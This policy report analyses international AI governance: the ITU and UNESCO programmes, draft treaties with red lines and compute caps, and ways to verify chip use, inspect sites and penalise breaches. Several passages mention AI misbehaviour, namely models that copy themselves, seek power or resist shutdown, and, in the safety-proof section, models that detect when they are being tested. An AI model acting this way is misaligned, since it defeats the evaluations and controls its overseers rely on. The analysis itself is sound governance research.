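Chile was the first to complete the process. In May 2024 its government published an updated national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI, and UNESCO presents both as results of its work there. The assessment probably helped, but it was not the only cause. Members of Congress had already introduced an AI bill in April 2023, and the government's bill sorts systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does. The process seems most useful to officials who already want a policy and need a plan, evidence and an outside body's support.

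A careful evaluator would look for a measure that appeared first in an assessment and later in a law or budget. A new national strategy is weaker evidence, since many governments were writing one anyway.

The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. The Recommendation therefore has little influence over the government of the country where most leading frontier developers are based.

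### The objections, and how well the replies answer them

Critics argue that promoting AI crowds out efforts to restrain it. A minister who has announced farming and skills projects can claim success without ever discussing dangerous systems. The ITU's own report lends the critics some support by praising the programme for "creating viral moments that significantly elevate ITU's visibility". Small diplomatic missions also have few people to send to meetings, so a week at a technology fair leaves them less time for other talks.

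But governments probably wouldn't agree on limits even if the summit disappeared. The United States opposes them for its own reasons, and most poorer countries put access first because they need it. The shared venue is a stronger ground for complaint, because holding the UN's only universal meeting on AI governance next to a large exhibition of AI products gives the organisers a reason to keep exhibitors happy.

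Companies help pay for the programme. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is a partner in training for high-school teachers and AI clubs in five African countries. The consultancy Deloitte, which sells advice on AI, worked with the ITU on a report about AI's impact. Neither arrangement is improper in itself, and the ITU says it needs more money for its AI work. In 2025 Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said the organisers had pressed her shortly before her keynote speech to cut material from it, including a slide critical of Meta. Her account does not show that a sponsor asked for the cuts. The ITU could reduce suspicion of sponsor influence by publishing what each sponsor pays and having people who are not involved in fundraising choose the speakers.

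The objection that these bodies do not bind frontier developers is correct. No ITU or UNESCO text requires OpenAI or Moonshot AI to test a model, report an incident or delay a release.

Defenders usually reply that these bodies have wide membership, trust and technical competence. Their membership is wide, and that gives their standards reach. Trust is harder to measure. In Doha, ITU members re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). The vote shows confidence in her and in the ITU's traditional work, but some of the votes may have come from governments that want the ITU to stay out of AI policy.

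The ITU's expertise is strong but narrow. Its engineers know how to make equipment from different countries work together, and its AI standards cover tasks such as managing mobile networks, compressing images and judging speech quality. Testing whether a frontier model can deceive its developers or help make a weapon takes other skills, which AI safety institutes have and the ITU mostly lacks. Securing AI agents requires both kinds of expertise, so the ITU would benefit from inviting the institutes to join its work on agent security.

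### Binding force and practical effect

Neither programme creates a legal duty to restrain AI. The ITU could host negotiations on such a duty, and the expert group's report includes a proposal for one from Richard Hill, a former ITU official. He proposed adding a clause to the telecommunication treaty saying that states "shall ensure" AI never has full autonomous control of critical systems in the international network. He also wanted states to make the builders of such AI accountable for what it produces.

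On the three-part test, Hill's wording is strong on obligation and fairly precise, but the proposal gives no outside body the power to judge a breach. It would also apply only to AI used in the telecommunication network, so a company could train a dangerous model for any other purpose without breaking the rule. After 2012, the United States is unlikely to accept even this limited rule.

The practical effect is greater, mainly in countries with few AI rules. In October 2025 the ITU launched a course on AI governance with participants from 33 countries, who draft five-year plans for their governments. A plan changes what a state does if it becomes a law or a budget line. The ITU should find out how many do, because its published figures mostly count activity. Its annual list of UN projects on AI grew from 406 in 2024 to 729 in 2025, which shows only that agencies are active. When it reviewed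 more than 100 of its own AI activities in 2025, it used criteria such as strategic priority, funding and potential to grow, but did not name results as a criterion.

Pledges could help if someone checks whether they are kept. The ITU and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched one in Antalya on 16 November 2026, in which governments and companies commit to "measurable actions" on AI's environmental footprint (ITU 2026). If the signatories publish their energy use before and after signing, outsiders can tell whether the pledge had any effect.

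The summit is a good place for a government with a small AI team to find partners and training. But if the government can send only one person to Geneva each year, it would probably achieve more by sending an engineer to the study group on AI agents than by sending a minister to speak at the summit.

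## Writing limits on dangerous AI development

No ITU or UNESCO text stops developers from building anything. A treaty that did would need wording precise enough for a government to know when it had broken the rule. Drafters can forbid a use or a behaviour (a "red line"), cap an input such as compute, or allow development to continue only if the developer meets a safety condition. The clauses below are illustrations based on published proposals.

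| Type of limit | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Red line | No party shall allow anyone to deploy an AI system that can copy itself to another computer without a named person's approval of that copy. |
| Compute cap | No party shall allow training that brings the total compute used to train a model above 10^24 operations. |
| Safety condition | No party shall allow training above 10^25 operations to pass an agreed checkpoint until two safety institutes confirm in writing that the developer has shown the risk to be acceptable. |

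### Forbidding a use or a behaviour

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes two kinds of red line. A ban on a use applies to people, so a police force could own software able to track everyone in a public square but could not use it for that. A ban on a behaviour applies to the system, so a developer would have to build a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon even when a user tries to trick it.

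Red lines are easy to explain, and governments can agree on one without agreeing about the rest of AI policy. The United States and China did this when they affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A ban on a specific use of AI also doesn't go out of date when chips get faster.

The hard part is defining the terms. The article suggests starting with one case that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, then using further examples to narrow the grey area between them. This should work for self-replication, because copying is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define. The article offers a possible test, whether an action leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future, but that could cover an agent that installs a program its user asked for. Exceptions also need careful wording. If a rule forbids copying "without human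 authorisation", a manager could sign one standing approval for all copies, so the sample clause requires approval of each one.

Even a well-defined behaviour may be impossible to rule out. The article acknowledges that many developers of large language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Nobody fully understands how the models produce their answers, and attackers search for prompts that make them fail, so a low error rate in ordinary tests proves little. The article proposes setting the standard anyway, as regulators do for nuclear plants, and making developers redesign systems that cannot meet it. Applying the standard strictly today would keep many of the most capable models off the market. A government that signs a ban on self-replication may not expect this, so supporters should explain it beforehand.

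A behavioural red line is failing if developers keep releasing models on the strength of tests that could not have detected a breach.

### What the two public calls ask for

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Bengio and Ressa, who now co-chair the UN's scientific panel; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China.

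The campaign gives examples of red lines but does not endorse any particular one. Some examples would forbid uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Others would forbid behaviours by AI systems, such as self-replication, and Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed some of these at their Beijing meeting. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six concerns came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

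That agreement covers only topics, among people who chose to attend, and disputes are likely to begin over the wording. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. A strict version would outlaw powerful open-weight models, since nobody can recall them after release. Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases such models, was able to sign the call because it leaves the red lines undefined. The six topics also need different negotiators. Autonomous weapons, for example, fall outside the civilian mandates of the UN panel and WAICO.

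Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 24 November 2026, Euronews reported a new appeal with a new deadline in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the statement as the starting point for its draft treaty.

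The statement is more demanding than the red-lines call because it would stop something that several leading companies openly want to build. As a legal rule it would have two gaps. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a ban on the result doesn't identify the run to stop. The statement also doesn't appoint anyone to decide when scientists agree or the public consents, so a government eager to build could declare both conditions met, and an opponent could always point to a dissenting scientist. Amodei's objection to any pause, that democracies must not let authoritarian states build the technology first, applies here too. Supporters can answer that the prohibition would also bind those states, but the strength of that answer depends on how well their compliance can be checked.

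In their draft, Scher and colleagues at MIRI address the identification problem by presuming that any AI development that breaks the draft's limits without permission is an attempt to build superintelligence. Most of these limits are numerical.

### Capping compute

To find how much compute a training run uses, multiply the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the number of seconds. Suppose that a company trains a model for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, but achieves only 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data:

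10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

If the engineers raise the 40% to 50%, the same chips perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in the same month. A company that declared a run of 10^25 operations could therefore exceed that total by 30% without adding a chip. The treaty must also define an operation, because chips work faster when they use less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the actual total and its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format.

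*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four set thresholds. Besides the MIRI draft, these are a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The last column shows how long the 10,000 chips in the example would take to reach the threshold for each ban.

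| Draft | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | About 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 | About 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | About 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | About 8 years |

The compute thresholds in the strictest and loosest proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Nobody can calculate how much compute makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold. The thresholds also seem to rise with the size of existing models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that in 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted to reserve training above 10^24 operations for an international laboratory. Two years later, Miotti's proposed ban began at 10^27.

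Two of the drafts also limit a cluster's speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 operations a second, roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 operations, so in practice the speed limit would stop a developer long before the limit on total operations did. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, which cuts the time to about four months.

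The main advantage of a compute cap is that governments can apply it before anyone builds a dangerous system. They don't have to predict what a model will do, and they can estimate a cluster's capacity before training begins. The EU's AI Act already uses a compute threshold to place extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, although it does not ban them.

### Why a fixed number wears out

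Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. If the trend holds, a developer could match it after one year with 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's cap, and after a little over five years with 10^22, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

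Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further or letting it compute for longer before it answers. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that predate the agreement, because the weights of many such models are already public. But letting a model compute for longer before it answers doesn't change its weights, so this doesn't count towards any of the draft's training limits.

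The limit on further training may also have a loophole. The draft does not make clear whether ten runs of 9 × 10^22 operations on the same model count as ten lawful runs or one breach. Inspectors could refuse the later runs, since every run above 10^22 needs approval, but adding the words "in total" to the limit would remove the ambiguity.

Most drafts expect to revise their numbers, in different ways:

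- Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.
- Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think reviews may be needed every couple of months.
- Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes set and revise the number.
- Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

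The 30-day rule is quick, but it lets either country restore the old, higher cap by withholding its approval. A drafter could reverse the default, so that the cap falls by two-thirds each year unless both countries agree to keep it. Even then, the cap can't fall forever because, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, a lower threshold means more people are able to violate it, and their smaller clusters are harder to find. A lawful model that performs as well as the models the cap was meant to prevent would be a clear sign that the cap no longer works.

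### Requiring proof of safety

Most people want AI development to continue when it is safe and stop when it isn't, and a safety condition comes closest to that. Scholefield and colleagues propose such a treaty. Above a compute threshold, safety institutes would test a model during development with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. Because the threshold only determines which models get scrutiny, a badly chosen one does less harm than it would in a ban.

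Deciding what counts as proof of safety is hard. American nuclear regulators aim for a chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has an accepted method for calculating the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Evaluation results are even harder to trust because, as the UN panel found, some models detect when they are being tested.

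Researchers also disagree about who should have to prove what. Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may also be harmless, because a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts with the relevant tasks. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, as in other high-risk industries, though they accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions.

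The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues contains both approaches. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies if they determine that it does. An institute that is unsure has neither been convinced that the risk is acceptable nor determined that it is unacceptable. Many cases will be like this, so a drafter has to decide whether development can continue in them. Stopping it would make the condition work much like a temporary ban, while allowing it may let a developer gain from inconclusive tests.

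The institutes would also need a right of access to models, which today's international network does not give them. Under the proposal, each institute would test models from its own country and accept the others' results, so the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's tests of Chinese models, and vice versa.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Auditors can check compliance with procedural rules more easily than a promise that a model is safe, but a company could follow every rule and still build a dangerous model. A safety condition has probably failed if every model passes, or if developers meet it by repeating the tests they ran before the treaty.

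### The MIRI draft and its conditional rival

Scher and colleagues wanted a treaty that could delay superintelligence for decades if necessary, so they proposed limiting chips and research as well as training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. The treaty's technical body would track new chips from the factory, and members normally could not sell them to countries outside the agreement.

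The research rules would either ban or supervise work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but without restrictions the threefold yearly efficiency gain would continue, and governments might eventually have to monitor home computers. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

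| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the main threshold | Ban | Allowed, with a pause if auditors find unacceptable risk |
| Who controls the number | The United States and China | AI safety institutes |
| Research | Bans or supervises work that makes general AI more capable | No restrictions |
| Chips | Moves all but the smallest clusters to declared sites | Tracks sales; cloud companies report customers' use |
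| Military systems | Covers them, with lighter inspection of sensitive sites | Ideally covers them |

The conditional treaty would require much less of governments and could start with measures that already exist in other industries, such as security audits. But it does not restrict algorithmic progress, so its threshold would become outdated sooner. It also relies on institutes to recognise danger in time, which the MIRI draft assumes nobody can do.

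Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept their treaty soon, and sketch six stages as one possible route:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on high-risk systems each year, and give notice of very large training runs.
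3. They negotiate limits and test ways to monitor chips.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the delay to work on safety and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence under agreed controls.

The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 belongs in stage 2. Advance notice of training runs would be a natural next step, since neither country would have to build less. Companies may also be more open to limits than they were in 2025. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

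### The main objections

A halt would deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, as well as losses for industry and financial markets. They reply that current models would stay in use, that the treaty's technical body could exempt projects such as medical systems and self-driving cars, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The survey they cite only partly supports that figure. In 2023, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put it lower.

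A lower estimate doesn't defeat the argument, since even a 1% chance of extinction implies an expected loss of about 80 million lives. But a treaty should get credit only for the risk it removes. If the risk is 10%, a halt might reduce it to, say, 4%, but not to zero, because a secret project could still succeed. Governments would have to weigh that reduction against the treatments and other advances that would arrive years late. The case for a halt lasting decades therefore depends heavily on how well the treaty would work, which the proposal acknowledges is hard to predict.

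The MIRI draft underrates the objection that it would concentrate power. It would have governments gather most AI chips in monitored sites and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a fair reply to people who would let the race continue, but not to those who prefer a less intrusive treaty. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could also amend the treaty if its members agreed. Other countries could comment, but amendments would take effect without their consent. Before signing, a middle power should ask for a vote on amendments.

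The third objection is that a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. The link between compute and ability is only an observed pattern, and a small model trained on the right biological data might be more dangerous than a large one used for harmless tasks. Scholefield and colleagues reply that compute is only an initial filter, and that institutes could add other measures. The alternatives they review also have problems, because nobody has a standard measure of data quality and developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is probably still the best trigger for scrutiny, but a treaty that used it would also need separate rules for specialised models in fields such as biology.

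A training cap may also come too late. Scher and colleagues based their limits on the view that using the models of August 2025 did not seem to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once models could do so, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training. That point may be close, given what the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models. Governments that agreed on a training cap in 2027 would therefore also have to decide which existing models could still be used for AI research, and under whose supervision.

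## Checking compliance, answering breaches and leaving an agreement

A government that accepts a limit on AI will want to know whether the other parties are keeping it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking compliance into three problems: stopping chips at known sites from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go only to known sites, and finding existing chips at undeclared sites. They sort the measures in eight published proposals by the problem each one addresses. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Two proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, include no measures for finding hidden sites, although both would ban training above a fixed amount of compute.

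The measures also differ in how ready they are. The ratings below start from Ansari's April 2026 assessment and take account of later tests.

| Check | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking production and sales | How many advanced chips exist and who bought them | Partly in use, but no international register exists |
| Checking a chip's location | Whether it is still where its owner says | Visits work today; remote checks could start within about a year |
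| Inspecting declared data centres | Whether the chips match the declaration | Works today |
| Measuring a chip's electricity use | Whether it is training a model | Demonstrated on a small scale |
| Meters and off-switches in chips | How much work a chip has done, and whether it may continue | Only proposed |
| Examining training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Early research |
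| Satellite images and electricity records | Whether a large undeclared site may exist | Works today for large sites |
| Whistleblower reports | What people inside a project are doing | Works where the law protects them |

### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors could count new chips at a handful of places because production is concentrated. TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins advanced processors to memory, and only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. A register could assign each chip an ID at the factory and track it until its owner scraps it. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort.

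Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Further work could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

American authorities have already secretly put location trackers in selected chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected.

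A remote location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a coded question, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal could travel further and back in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Georgetown University's CSET compared five kinds of location check and found that only this one and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the remote check.

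However, the check gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and it depends on secret keys stored in the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead of by stored keys. Their method matched chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

The US Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips through the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a sponsor of the bill that the company could carry out the checks. Congress is considering the bill as part of the annual defence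 act. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the defence act's final text in December.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, see export checks as a chance to test tools that a later international agreement would need. The checks would test only part of what that agreement would require. The bill covers chips that leave the United States, but China would also want to know about the ones that stay. According to the CAIS Action Fund, which defends the bill, companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A treaty partner would be unlikely to accept the lack of an alert from an American company as proof of compliance.

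### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors at a data centre can compare serial numbers with the register and look for missing or extra machines. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. A 2026 American indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of deceiving inspectors about equipment that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the machines work, check the credentials of the people showing them around, and visit at random or at very short notice. Rehman complains that the Chip Security Act asks only for "periodic" audits, and even those are optional.

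The electricity that chips use may show what they are doing, which a count of chips doesn't. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23 hours of work. A program trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. This is progress, because as of April Ansari had found no published study that measured false alarms for this kind of check.

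The method is still far from ready for use in a treaty. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a reliable way to combine the readings. The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work, and inspectors would have to supervise that recording.

A meter inside the chip could count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to withstand an owner who wants to cheat. Governments with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but doing so to thousands would be slow and costly. Ansari therefore recommends that tampering should leave traces inspectors can find later, a more realistic standard than "tamper-proof".

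Inspectors could use training records to check whether a developer has described a training run truthfully. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used. Inspectors pick a stretch between two copies, repeat that part of the training on a computer both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. Researchers have published methods for this, but Ansari thinks they need much more work before a treaty can rely on them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would capture the data entering and leaving a cluster so that it can be checked later.

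Limits on research, like those in the MIRI draft, would need closer examination. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses automated review of code and training data, and notes that the value of such review depends on how many of the relevant chips inspectors monitor.

If these methods leave doubt, inspectors can ask the operator to turn chips off, because it is easier to check that a chip is off than to check what it is computing. This is largely why Koopmanschap and Barten think known sites can be checked even with today's tools. But they assess only technical feasibility. If an unexplained reading led to an order to switch off a data centre, a company that had spent billions on it would fight the order.

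Inspection also exposes secrets. The data that would show whether a training run stayed under a cap could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that better analysis increases this risk, because software that detects a forbidden run can also extract more intelligence from the same data. Governments might therefore find a better monitor harder to accept. Daley wants systems that report only whether the operator complied and that let the inspected country see exactly what information left the site, but accepts that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

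### Finding sites nobody declared

Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly because the cooling equipment is unusually big for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit at about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In the one study behind that figure, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a government is hiding it.

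If the utility cooperates, its electricity records give inspectors a list of places to check for data centres. The records alone can't confirm that a site is a data centre, because smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw nearly constant power day and night.

The size limit matters a lot for the choice of cap. Under the earlier compute example's assumptions, 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 operations in about a month. A developer would need about 100,000 H100s to reach Miotti's or Aguirre's ban at 10^27 within ten months. Outsiders therefore have a fair chance of seeing projects large enough to break the loosest caps, but they would probably miss some that could break the strictest. The MIRI draft tries to make up for this by requiring owners to move all but the smallest clusters to declared sites.

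Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if chip tracking works, the search for hidden sites is needed only at the start, because no new chips can reach those sites afterwards. Most of the effort under an agreement should therefore go into the first declarations. Each party could submit purchase records along with its list of sites, so the others can compare the number of chips it bought with the number it declared.

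People can reveal activity that satellites can't see, and five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but no international body yet offers a safe way to report a secret government project. Such a body would need to accept reports directly, protect the whistleblower's family and perhaps arrange asylum. Whistleblowers are less likely to expose small projects because they employ fewer people. If a country suddenly forbade its AI researchers to travel or speak to inspectors, that would be a strong warning sign.

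### What random inspections can prove

Suppose a country declares 50 sites and one of them breaks the rules. Inspectors visit 10 sites at random in each round and always recognise a breach when they visit. They have a 20% chance of finding it in one round. If the breach continues and each round is a fresh random draw, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so they have about an 89% chance of finding it within ten rounds.

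The next column assumes that inspectors recognise the breach on only half their visits to the site where it occurs. The last column assumes that they recognise it on every visit to that site, but that there is a 30% chance the country never declared the site.

| Rounds | Breach at a declared site | Inspectors recognise it half the time | 30% chance the site is undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 14% |
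| 5 | 67% | 41% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 69% |

More rounds of inspection can make up for imperfect inspectors, but not for an undeclared site, because it can't be selected for inspection. In the last column, the chance of detection can't rise above 70% however often the inspectors return. The other 30%, the chance that the cheating is at an undeclared site, is also unlikely to stay fixed, since better inspections at declared sites give a cheat more reason to work somewhere else. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites, and the discovery led to the stronger powers the agency gained in 1997.

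Six of the eight proposals therefore include challenge inspections, which let parties demand a visit to a site they suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had them since 1997, but no member has requested one. A request amounts to a public accusation, and a refusal or an innocent explanation would embarrass the accuser. An AI agreement could make these inspections routine by letting each party request a few every year without giving a reason.

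How soon inspectors find a breach matters as much as their chance of eventually finding it. If inspection rounds are monthly and a forbidden run takes one month, inspectors have about a 20% chance of catching it in progress. To raise this to 80%, they would have to visit 40 of the 50 sites every month. Continuous monitoring would help more than extra visits.

How much certainty verification must provide is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from the science. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspectors. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat any imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is impossible to verify. Daley suggests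 that both sides test verification methods together before committing to a negotiating position.

Some critics reject the whole approach. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that counting and capping suit weapons, not a general-purpose technology on which whole industries depend. This objection is too sweeping, because inspectors can count chips. It is stronger against rules about how people use chips, since civilian and military users can share a cluster.

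### Making a penalty credible

In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on membership, a country gained 0.5 by racing while its rival held back. A penalty removes that incentive if its size, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds 0.5. With an 89% chance of detection, a penalty of about 0.6 is enough. With a 62% chance, it must be more than 0.8, and with a 20% chance, more than 2.5. Weak verification therefore requires harsher penalties, which governments are less willing to carry out. The parties must also detect the breach before the developer has finished the model and copied it.

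**Consultation** should come first, because a broken meter or a late form will explain many suspected breaches. It works if the parties set a deadline, agree beforehand what happens if they are not satisfied, and pause the suspected training run in the meantime. Otherwise, the run could finish before a 60-day consultation does. Repeated requests for more time would show that a party is using the procedure to stall.

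**Losing access to chips** is a serious threat to a country that imports them. It is less serious for China, which is building its own, and for the United States, which designs most of the leading chips. A supplier also has to sell chips before it can threaten to stop. Washington's decision to sell H200s to China might have created that leverage, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the sales helped Chinese developers in the short term without apparently changing China's plan to replace American technology. The threat will weaken further as more countries learn to make advanced chips.

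Off-switches could strengthen the response to a breach by affecting chips already in use. In the designs Ansari reviews, a chip needs regular authorisation to keep working, and some versions would require approval from several governments. No such system is ready, and few countries would install chips that a rival could disable. Shared control might make the chips more acceptable, but it would also let any government whose approval was required shut down chips that another country's hospitals depend on.

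**The threat of losing shared benefits** can deter breaches by countries that don't make chips. An agreement might offer its members computing time, medical models, help with cyberdefence or a share of the income from advanced AI. Members must be able to lose these benefits, so a steady service works better than a single gift. A country that breaks the rules can keep a donated data centre but can lose access to a model hosted abroad. The benefits also have to be worth more than what a country could buy on the open market. As cheap open-weight models improve, ordinary access to AI will be a weaker incentive, and security help or guaranteed income may be worth more.

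Benefit sharing is unlikely to restrain the United States or China, because they would be providing most of the benefits. Its main use is to persuade other countries to report their chips and refuse to host forbidden training. The promised benefits need a budget and a delivery date, because members that accept inspections in the first year and are still waiting for their promised computing time in the third will have little to lose by leaving.

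**Sanctions** are hard to impose through the UN because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its validity. An AI agreement could similarly suspend trade privileges automatically unless a large majority of members voted to keep them.

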